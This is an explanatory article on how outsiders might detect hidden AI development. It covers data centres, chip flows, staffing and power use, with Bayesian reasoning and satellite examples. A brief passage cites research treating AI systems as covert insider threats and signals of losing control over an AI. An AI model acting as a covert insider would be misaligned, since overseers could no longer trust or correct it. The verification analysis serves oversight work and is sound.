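# Observable evidence of hidden AI development: facilities, resource flows, organisations and operations

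## Hidden AI development and the four families of evidence

Hidden AI development is the building, training or improving of advanced artificial intelligence by a state or company that conceals the work from those entitled to know about it or trying to find out, such as a treaty partner, a regulator or an intelligence service. The subject is part of the study of verification, which covers how one party can check that another keeps to a rule, and it borrows much of its vocabulary from nuclear arms control. Most of the interest comes from proposals for international limits on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI work if it cannot trust that its rivals are restraining theirs. Hidden development can also be a concern without any agreement, for instance when a government restricts exports of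 AI chips and wants to know where the chips went.

A large AI project needs chips, buildings, electricity, cooling, money and skilled people. It has to get most of these from others, so suppliers, utilities, banks and its staff's former colleagues each have some information about it. It also leaves physical traces, such as a cooling plant or a plume of heat, that anyone with the right instrument can observe.

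### What large-scale AI development needs

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts these weights little by little as it processes text, images or other data. Running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Both training and inference require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, abbreviated FLOP. AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic, and a cluster is a set of these chips networked to work on one task.

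Clusters use different chips, so analysts measure their computing capacity in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. If a newer chip does twice the work of an H100, 5,000 of them count as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, since chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.

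A worked example shows the scale. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, which gives 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 operations. Dividing one by the other gives 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With a tenth of the chips the same run would take more than nine months. (Frontier runs have grown since 2024, so a comparable project today would need more chips or more time.)

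Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously, roughly as much as eight thousand American homes, and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Over 29 days, they would use about 7 gigawatt-hours. Nearly all of that energy turns into heat, which the operator must remove. This is why Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists sophisticated cooling alongside chips, large data centres and electricity among the requirements for training the most advanced models.

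The other needs leave less physical traces. Very few firms supply the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. A large order therefore appears in the records of companies that outsiders can identify in advance. Payments pass through banks, which governments could require to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the researchers who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands. In a population that small, colleagues may well notice when a group of specialists changes employer or stops publishing.

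Algorithms and data, the remaining inputs, take up hardly any space. Scher regards chips and data centres as the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Physical evidence therefore mostly indicates computing capacity, and reveals much less about how it was used. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, without each other's cooperation, states can learn the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power, but no reliable detail about the computations themselves.

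### Three ways to hide

The simplest case is the unknown site, a data centre whose existence or purpose outsiders do not know. A state might build one on a military base, or a company might convert a warehouse into one. The main difficulty is finding the building.

Undeclared use takes place in a known data centre. The operator says that the machines serve commercial customers, but some of them train a model that it has not disclosed, so finding the building does not reveal this use. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps data centres from satellite images and public records, has had a similar difficulty with ordinary commercial use. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the institute as conceding that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it and how much, because AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon,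 sometimes under secret arrangements.

A project that uses rented or scattered capacity has no single site of its own, because it leases machines from cloud companies or splits the work among many modest clusters. Knowing who owns a building may not reveal who uses it. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe American and Chinese companies leasing space under the same roof. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that advances in distributed training, in which distant clusters cooperate on one model, could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on a large training run. They expect violators of a ban on large runs to work this way, even though a developer with nothing to hide would prefer a few big data centres.

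Baker and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions when they describe what a verifier must rule out. They separate undeclared uses of declared clusters from undeclared clusters, which include large decentralised collections of chips. They also allow for an undeclared cluster inside a known data centre, which falls between the two. A violator needs only one route to succeed and will presumably choose the one where detection is least likely. A check that covers unknown sites very well and undeclared use badly is therefore, on their analysis, about as good as its coverage of undeclared use. A violator could also combine routes, since two violations that are each too small to matter might add up to a large one.

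### Who hides from whom, and what the law requires

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with highly competent security and perhaps secret data centres; an established AI developer, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding; and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Unknown sites suit states best, since a state can shield a building from scrutiny by its own planning offices and press. A known company would more likely turn to undeclared use. Researchers with little money would probably have to rent computing power or make do with a small cluster.

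Their work counts as undeclared only if there is a duty to declare it. As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to oblige a state to declare its AI data centres or training runs. The nearest diplomatic development is the dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September. It consists of an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The two presidents also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree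 on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. As reported, none of these undertakings involves listing sites or training runs.

Domestic law goes somewhat further. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of around 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and providers must notify the EU's AI Office without undue delay, according to a forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*. That is close to a duty to declare a large training run, though it attaches to a model and its provider and not to a building. In the United States the duties fall on developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* sets out three state laws:

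- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state and report such incidents within 72 hours.
- Illinois' SB 315, also from the start of 2027, imposes duties similar to California's and adds independent audits.

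AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A regulator who enforces them learns who the large developers are, but not necessarily where their hardware is. A bill in Congress would come closer to creating a register of sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) says it would require annual environmental reports from every AI data centre above 50 MW. The bill is not law, and federal rules on frontier models are also still competing proposals, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) shows.

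For now, then, the people trying to find a hidden project mostly have no legal right to information about it. Export control is the main exception. According to Baker and colleagues, the United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. It also allows some sales to China under licence. These controls give buyers a reason for diversion, which means moving chips from a lawful or declared channel into an undeclared one. Much of the verification literature, by contrast, describes how to check compliance with agreements that nobody has signed.

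### Signatures, sources and the sorting rule

A signature is an observable trace that a hidden activity tends to leave and that other activities leave less often. Secrecy is a poor signature because companies routinely keep ordinary data centres quiet while they buy land and power. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building* lists "Project Nova" and "Light Industrial" as labels that can stand in for "data center" in local planning papers. A row of large cooling towers beside a small, windowless building is a better signature, since few small buildings have them. Likelihood ratios measure how strong a signature is by comparing how probable the observation is with and without a hidden project.

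A source is how someone learns of the trace, such as a satellite, a customs record or a whistleblower. Signatures and sources do not correspond one to one. The Federation of American Scientists' study of two data centres, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compares features visible from orbit with milestones the companies had announced, so two sources cover the same buildings. A single satellite can also pick up several kinds of trace. Wasil and colleagues suggest that commercial satellites could detect specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and that infrared imaging could detect the heat of working chips. The cooling units are part of a building, the equipment is on its way to one, and the heat comes from machines in use.

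The four families group evidence by what leaves the trace rather than by which sensor records it. This helps an analyst consider what else might have caused each observation. Satellite images might show both cooling units and a delivery of servers, but the innocent explanations differ. The cooling units might belong to a cold store, and the servers might be going to a bank. Grouping by cause also helps because concealment tends to act on one cause at a time. Disguising a building, for example, does not hide the invoices for the chips inside it.

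| Family | What leaves the trace | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | The building and its fixed equipment | A cooling plant; an electrical substation |
| Resource-flow | Goods, energy or money moving to the project | A shipment of AI chips; a large payment for servers |
| Organisational | The people and institutions doing the work | A burst of specialised hiring; a research group that stops publishing |
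| Operational | The machines while they are in use | Waste heat; the hourly pattern of power draw |

Some families of evidence are easier for outsiders to observe than others. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal a loss of control over an AI system, classes several indicators as observable through open or semi-open sources, including departures of researchers and unusual shifts in a laboratory's hiring, procurement or research. Some of the most telling indicators, such as anomalous allocation of computing inside the laboratory, require privileged access. The study concerns a different danger, but the same obstacle applies to deliberately hidden projects, because outsiders can often see a laboratory's hiring but usually cannot see how it uses its chips.

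Not every way of hiding AI development leaves useful evidence in all four families. An unknown site has a building, deliveries, staff and running machines, any of which might give it away. When a known site is put to undeclared use, the building and most of the deliveries already have an accepted explanation, so detection depends mainly on organisational and operational evidence. A project on rented machines leaves traces at the owner's facility, but they look the same whoever the customer is. Contracts and payments probably offer more evidence.

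### Three hard cases

Evidence from electricity use falls into three of the four families. The substation is facility evidence, since it is fixed equipment, and it indicates how much power the site could draw. Monthly consumption is a resource flow and shows how much energy the site took in. The hour-by-hour pattern is operational evidence, since it comes from machines at work. Two sites can match on one of these measures and differ on another. A cluster drawing a constant 10 MW uses 7.2 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, as does a factory that draws 20 MW for twelve hours a day and then shuts down, but their hourly records look very different. Data centres run at a high, flat load, while the load of most commercial buildings rises and falls with the working day. A flat pattern is not proof of a data centre, however, because other users also have little daily variation. Koopmanschap and Barten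 name cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and continuous industrial processes among them.

One utility company may hold all of these records, in which case sorting them by source would obscure the differences between them. The monthly total is still useful. Wasil and colleagues argue that a reasonably accurate figure for a data centre's energy use could be converted into an approximate number of operations, though they think such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The conversion assumes that the building is a data centre, which the total alone cannot establish.

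A front company that buys chips for somebody else can leave evidence in two families. Its orders, shipments and payments are resource-flow evidence, while its ownership, directors and lack of visible business are organisational evidence. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows why it helps to keep the two apart. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed helped to provide restricted advanced chips to China. Shipping records and an inventory of its data centres would bear directly on that allegation, whereas facts about who owns or runs the company would help show on whose behalf it acts. A company may keep every chip where its licence says, or lose track of thousands, whether or not its ownership is transparent.

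Whistleblowers are sources of evidence, so they don't belong to any of the four families. An engineer might describe a machine hall under a warehouse (facility), crates that arrived through a trading company (resource-flow), forty colleagues who moved to an unnamed institute (organisational) and a training run that began in March (operational). Baker and colleagues similarly observe that whistleblower programmes apply to every one of their verification subgoals. The engineer's four statements belong to different families but all depend on one person's honesty and access, so an analyst has to record the source as well as the family. If the engineer resigns publicly, however, the resignation is itself an organisational signature, even if the engineer never describes anything.

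The rule requires some judgement in borderline cases. An electrical transformer on a lorry is a resource flow, but once workers have installed it beside the building, it is part of the facility. This seems tolerable because the two observations support different conclusions, the first that somebody bought a transformer and the second that this site has one.

### How published classifications sort the same evidence

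Existing classifications sort methods of verification, mostly to help people design agreements. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by the access each requires. Five are national technical means, which they define as methods a state can use without the approval of the state it is watching: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the suspected state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Two depend on rules requiring chips to report their location or unauthorised use. The scheme suits a government that wants to know which methods it could use immediately without anyone's permission.

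Baker and colleagues want verification to keep working if one layer fails. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information, which the public search for data centres relies on heavily, only as less robust supplements.

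Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a limit on computing power into three problems: keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and detecting capacity that is already hidden. They divide detection methods into physical detection and information gathering. After sorting the policies in eight published proposals, they conclude that detecting hidden capacity is likely to become intractable first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, with satellite surveillance reliable only above about 10 MW. They place financial intelligence and the detection of illegal chip trading under the control of new chips, separate from satellites and whistleblowers, although all four might point to the same building.

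| Evidence | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten | Four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | National technical means | Supplement to the six layers | Physical detection of hidden capacity | Facility, resource-flow or operational, depending on what the image shows |
| Electricity data | National technical means | Sensor layer, for meters inside data centres | Physical detection of hidden capacity | Facility, resource-flow and operational |
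| Whistleblower | National technical means | A layer of its own | Information gathering about hidden capacity | A source, in no family |

Other authors divide the field differently. Scher groups 28 mechanisms by target: covert projects, declared organisations, declared chips and non-proliferation. Scher and Thiergart organise theirs by policy goal, beginning with locating computing power. For that goal, they prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on finding secret data centres.

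The four-family scheme cuts across all of these, and none of these authors uses it. It suits someone who already has a trace and wants to know what produced it. It is a bad guide to what an observer can obtain. A photograph of a substation and the meter readings from the same site both concern electricity, but a foreign government can buy the photograph and would need permission or a spy to get the readings.

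## What one piece of evidence can establish

A photograph of an electrical substation is evidence that a site could take in a certain amount of power. People usually want to establish much more, for example that a particular government is secretly training a model it promised not to train. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

### Six levels of claim

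Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A DNA match may show whose blood is on a shirt without showing how it got there, let alone whether anyone committed a crime. The University of Dundee's *4.7 Hierarchy of propositions* groups such claims into four levels: sub-source (whose DNA profile this is), source (whose blood it is), activity (what somebody did) and offence (whether it was a crime). The value of a piece of evidence depends heavily on the level of the claim, and an expert's figure for one level does not carry over to a higher one.

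The six levels below adapt this idea to hidden AI development. The adaptation is new and is not an established standard.

| Level | Claim | What else could be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | A structure, or a stock of equipment, exists | Very little, if the image or record is genuine |
| 2. Type | The structure is a data centre | It is a cold store or a factory |
| 3. Capacity | It holds AI chips of roughly a given capacity | It holds ordinary servers, or half the halls are empty |
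| 4. Use | Someone uses the chips for large-scale AI development | The chips answer customers' queries, or stand idle |
| 5. Control | A particular actor controls the work | The actor is only the landlord, or a front for somebody else |
| 6. Breach | The actor concealed the activity, and it breaks a rule | The secrecy is lawful, or no rule applies |

An agreement could require more detail than the claim that someone is developing AI. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) lists claims that a verifier might want to confirm, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out and the results of evaluations.

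### One site and six claims

Suppose a satellite image shows a new windowless building of 2,000 square metres outside an industrial town, with a row of cooling towers and a substation that could deliver 12 MW beside it. The image establishes that the building exists. An analyst might reasonably suspect that it is a data centre, but a frozen-food warehouse also needs cooling and power. Evidence of underground sites can also be ambiguous. Scher and Thiergart caution that some ways of sensing buried construction may not distinguish a data centre from other works.

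Suppose a contractor then confirms that the halls contain rows of computers drawing 10 MW. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the computers could also be ordinary servers or cryptocurrency miners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, and conclude that the size of a facility's load does not by itself show that it is used for AI. A shipping record showing 10,000 H100s delivered to the address would be much better evidence of capacity, provided the chips stayed there.

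A delivery of ten thousand H100s shows that a training run of 10^25 operations could be completed in about a month. It doesn't show that the chips will be used that way, since they could spend the month answering customers' questions or waiting to be installed. If readings from a meter on the site then showed the pattern of a training run, the analyst would still not know who controlled the machines by deciding what they do. The land registry may not identify that party, because the listed owner may be only a landlord.

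Finally, evidence that a government ministry directs the work does not by itself establish a breach. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes verification between states as determining whether observed behaviour is consistent with restrictions that the parties have agreed. Without an agreed restriction, there is nothing for the ministry to violate. Forensic scientists similarly distinguish between proving an activity and proving an offence. In an example from the University of Dundee's *4.9 Activity level propositions*, proof that the defendant kicked the claimant leaves open whether the kick was lawful. The ministry may even have declared the site in confidence to its treaty partner, giving the partner all the information it is entitled to without informing the public.

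Small doubts about each step add up. Suppose the analyst is certain that the building exists and gives each of the five later claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. An analyst who inferred the breach because each step was likely would therefore be wrong roughly two times in three.

Not every accusation needs all six levels. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. If a rule bans data centres above some size, the building and its chips violate it regardless of how they are used. The same is true of export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American rules. That claim covers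 a stock of chips, its capacity and a breach, and it doesn't require knowing which buildings the chips are in or what they are used for.

The distinction also helps identify claims that go further than their evidence. Wasil and colleagues write that a sudden surge in chip imports to a region of concern, far beyond what its declared facilities need, would indicate non-compliance. That seems about right under a rule that requires the declaration of every chip, but too strong under a limit on training. The surge would establish existence and perhaps capacity, but the importer might be stockpiling before a price rise or waiting for a lawful data centre to open.

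### Which families reach which levels

The four families are useful at different levels. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, and they assume that the observation itself is genuine.

| Level | Facility | Resource-flow | Organisational | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Strong for buildings | Strong for stocks of chips | Weak: hiring suggests a project but not a place | Strong once machines run, since heat must have a source |
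| 2. Type | Strong for large sites, weak for small ones | Strong if servers go to a known address | Weak: job advertisements may mention data-centre work | Weak: other users also draw a flat load |
| 3. Capacity | Weak: fixed equipment gives only an upper limit | Strong if the chip count is reliable | Silent | Weak: power draw gives a rough figure if the chip type is known |
| 4. Use | Silent | Weak: a buyer may want the chips only for inference | Weak: the specialists' earlier work hints at the purpose | Strong with access to the site, weak from outside |
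| 5. Control | Weak: a military fence narrows the field | Weak: the payer may be a front company | Strong | Silent |
| 6. Breach | Weak: camouflage suggests concealment | Strong for rules on chip sales, otherwise weak | Weak: false ownership suggests concealment | Strong for limits on training if there is access, otherwise weak |

Outsiders find it hardest to establish how a facility is used, but access makes this much easier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect synchronous training hidden in a workload the operator has declared as inference.

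It can be easier to establish who controls chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large facilities. Owning chips is not quite the same as controlling the work they do, but knowing who owns them narrows down who might control that work.

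Whistleblowers, being sources, do not appear in the table, though one of them might speak to all six levels.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio measures how strong or weak a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation doesn't help decide whether the hypothesis is true.

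A cooling tower on a small building is good evidence that the building is a data centre, but almost no evidence of what kind of chips are inside. In a US survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower. Suppose that 90 per cent of 10 MW data centres in buildings of that size have one (an invented figure). The likelihood ratio for "this small building is a 10 MW data centre" is then 90 divided by 3, or 30. For the further claim that the data centre holds AI chips and not ordinary servers, the ratio is about 1, because an ordinary data centre of the same power has to remove the same heat, so the probability of a tower is about 90 per cent in both cases.

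How much to believe after seeing the towers also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among all the candidates examined. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

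In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the observation:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the towers given a data centre, and P(H | E) is the chance of a data centre given the towers. Confusing the two is a very common mistake, and the resulting error can be enormous when targets are rare.

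### Screening 20,000 buildings

Suppose that an analyst screens 20,000 buildings, of which five contain hidden clusters. The test flags 95 per cent of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings. The performance and the number of clusters are invented, but the number of buildings is realistic for a worldwide search: Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. On average, the search would give these results:

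| | Hidden cluster | Other building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.75 | 200 | 205 |
| Not flagged | 0.25 | 19,795 | 19,795 |
| Total | 5 | 19,995 | 20,000 |

About 5 of the 205 alarms are true and 200 are false, so an alarm is right about 2 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds before the test are 5 to 19,995, or about 1 to 4,000, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 95 divided by 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 42, a probability of 2.3 per cent. The test is quite good, since it raises the odds 95-fold, but the probability is still low because the starting odds were very low.

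A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a test that caught every hidden cluster would add only a quarter of a true alarm on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave about 20 false alarms, and about 19 per cent of all alarms would be correct. Repeating the same test on the flagged buildings would probably achieve little, because whatever made a cold store look like a data centre the first time would still be there.

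The choice of which buildings to search matters as much as the test. If all five clusters were above 10 MW and the analyst could limit the search to 1,000 buildings of that size, the original test would produce about 10 false alarms, and about a third of all alarms would be right. Searching for small clusters means searching far more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 0.1 MW site resembles mid-size commercial electricity customers, which number in the millions. If the five clusters were hidden among a million buildings, the same test would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 2,000 would be right.

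Nobody knows the base rate. If the 20,000 buildings included 50 hidden clusters instead of five, an alarm would be right about 19 per cent of the time, and if they included none, every alarm would be false. Chip counts can limit the guess. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would fill at most 66 clusters of 10,000, and many of those chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres. An analyst should therefore try several base rates and report how much the answer changes.

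### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio. If no hidden project exists, a careful search will find nothing, ignoring false alarms that further checks would remove. The search can also find nothing because it missed a project that does exist. The more likely the search was to detect a project, the stronger the evidence that none exists.

Suppose that an analyst initially gives a 20 per cent chance to one hidden cluster in a region. After a search that finds nothing, the chance becomes:

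| Chance that the search would have found the cluster | Remaining chance that it exists |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

In the last row, the search would miss an existing cluster one time in ten. The odds before the search are 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 1, and the odds afterwards are 1 to 40. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the left-hand column, because people tend to overrate the chance that a search would have found something when they have worked hard on it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insider threats, observes that organisations systematically underestimate covert insiders because they mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence.

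The detection rate also differs between projects, so a search that finds nothing can be reassuring about large clusters but almost no evidence against small ones. Satellite searches are much better at finding large sites, and Baker and colleagues doubt that inspections would easily find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. The 20 per cent might combine a 10 per cent chance of a large cluster, which the search would find nine times in ten, with a 10 per cent chance of a small one, which it would find one time in ten. If the search found nothing, the chance of the large cluster would fall to about 1 per cent, while the chance of the small one would stay at 10 per cent.

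The same rule applies to human sources. Scher and Thiergart argue that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can add confidence that secret AI development is not taking place. Silence from these sources is informative to the extent that someone who knew of such development would have been able and willing to talk. Silence from a laboratory whose staff speak freely to inspectors is much stronger evidence than silence from a closed military town.

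Sometimes the missing trace is one the project could hardly do without. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. A site whose grid connection can deliver only 20 MW is very unlikely to be running that many chips, unless it generates its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart consider covert generation on this scale possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The lack of a larger grid connection is therefore strong evidence that the site isn't running that many chips on grid power, but weaker evidence that it isn't running them on a private power plant.

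The opposite mistake is to treat a search that finds nothing as proof of skilful concealment. If the search was more likely to find something when a project exists than when none does, finding nothing lowers the probability of a project, even if only slightly. Governments may find this hard to accept because, as Panda observes, worst-case scenarios are harder to set aside when the consequences of a technology are great.

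### Evidence that starts an inquiry and evidence that settles one

A 2 per cent chance is a poor basis for accusing anyone, but it can be a good reason to look again. The screening test narrowed 20,000 buildings to 205 while keeping, on average, 95 per cent of the hidden clusters. If a closer look takes one working day per building, one analyst can check the remaining buildings in less than a year, whereas checking all 20,000 would take about eighty years.

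Forensic practice separates evidence that starts an inquiry from evidence that settles it. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide to evidence in legal cases, distinguishes investigative advice from evaluative expert opinion. The first helps an investigator work out what might explain a trace and where to look next, and the second helps a court judge how strongly the trace supports one stated claim over another. Evidence that starts an inquiry should rarely miss a real case and should be cheap to collect for many candidates. Once few candidates remain, the evidence used to settle the inquiry can be slow and expensive to collect, but it should rarely arise by innocent means.

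Wasil and colleagues give precedents for the first role. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan inspections. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of suspicious activity led investigators to an international bribery scheme, though presumably the report alone could not have convicted anyone. Several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million followed. Baker and colleagues similarly see satellite images and open-source information as most helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

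The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision it supports. Ordering another satellite image costs little, so odds of 1 to 42 are probably good enough. Suppose a government wants 95 per cent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, before it publicly accuses a treaty partner. After the alarm, the further evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 800. The alarm cannot count towards that 800, because it has already moved the odds from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 42. People who both run the search and write the assessment can easily count it twice by listing it again as a suspicious fact about the building.

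An inspection can establish what a building contains without establishing how it is used. Inspectors who find frozen vegetables have ruled out a data centre in the halls they saw, and therefore any AI computing capacity or training there. If they find 10,000 H100s, they have confirmed the computing capacity but may still not know what it is used for. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run.

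## Facility evidence: buildings, cooling and power equipment

Outsiders can collect much of the facility evidence without permission, because most of a data centre's heavy equipment stands outdoors, where commercial satellites photograph it. Outsiders can often use these images to estimate how much power a large site could use, but the images show much less about small and underground sites.

### What a satellite image shows

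Images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer are sharp enough to pick out most of the equipment at a large data centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The table combines FAS's descriptions with those in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute maps AI data centres.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, usually with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, though it has lorries and loading bays around its edges |
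| Substation | A grey concrete lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | It may serve a neighbour; in China and the Gulf it may be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks | Many sites have none, because their power comes from elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Small rectangular units in rows beside the hall, without fans | Their capacity can be far below the site's peak load |
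| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large circular fans | Many other big buildings have them |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of many small fans | The fans show up only in images sharper than 30 centimetres a pixel |
| Fence | A line around the site, with a few entrances | Most industrial sites have one |

No single feature is enough to identify a data centre. Epoch AI distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. A fence is very weak evidence. In May 2024, five months before the owner announced a 100 MW data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, images of the site showed two fenced yards and some temporary storage units. The yards could have belonged to any building work.

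Counting equipment is occasionally enough to establish a breach. The AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, which FAS calls a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, within the limit of 15 in its later permit. Outsiders could check this rule because turbines are large and stand outdoors, but they could not check a limit on training runs by counting anything comparable.

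### Watching a site go up

FAS divides construction into eight stages: clearing the site, laying out the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installing the cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Most of the features that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse appear in the seventh stage. That stage may not begin for a year or more, and until then an analyst may know only that a large building is under construction.

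The slow pace of construction does help a searcher. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025, about 20 months later. Yearly photographs of the region would have shown the work before any chips were running.

Images taken during construction also remain useful after a building is finished. Once the roof is on, an ordinary satellite photograph does not show the interior, but earlier images of the foundations may show how many rows of server racks the operator planned. An analyst who later becomes suspicious of the building can consult archive images, which are easier to obtain than new ones.

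Analysts can also use images to check an operator's claims. Khazna, the company building the Ajman site, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion around August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", and the announcement was probably just optimistic marketing. The same comparison would work for a treaty partner's declared opening date for a site.

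### Why cooling is the most telling sign

The operator has to move the chips' heat outdoors, so the cooling plant has to grow with the computing load. The size of other equipment is a less reliable guide to that load. A substation can serve several customers. Backup generators often match a site's peak load, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than that. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the institute concentrates on cooling because it is a useful clue to power, which can be used to estimate computing capacity and cost.

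Work began on three zones of the Horinger campus at the same time. The western and southern zones later acquired enough cooling to suggest AI work, but the northern zone did not, so Epoch AI treats only the first two as AI facilities. An analyst who looked only at the buildings might have counted all three.

Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. For now, a lack of visible cooling is only moderate evidence that a large building contains no AI chips.

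Visible cooling equipment also indicates a site's capacity, which may exceed its current use. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* records 17 cooling units already on the roof of a building whose shell was still under construction. Epoch AI estimates that even finished sites typically use only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

### From fans to chips

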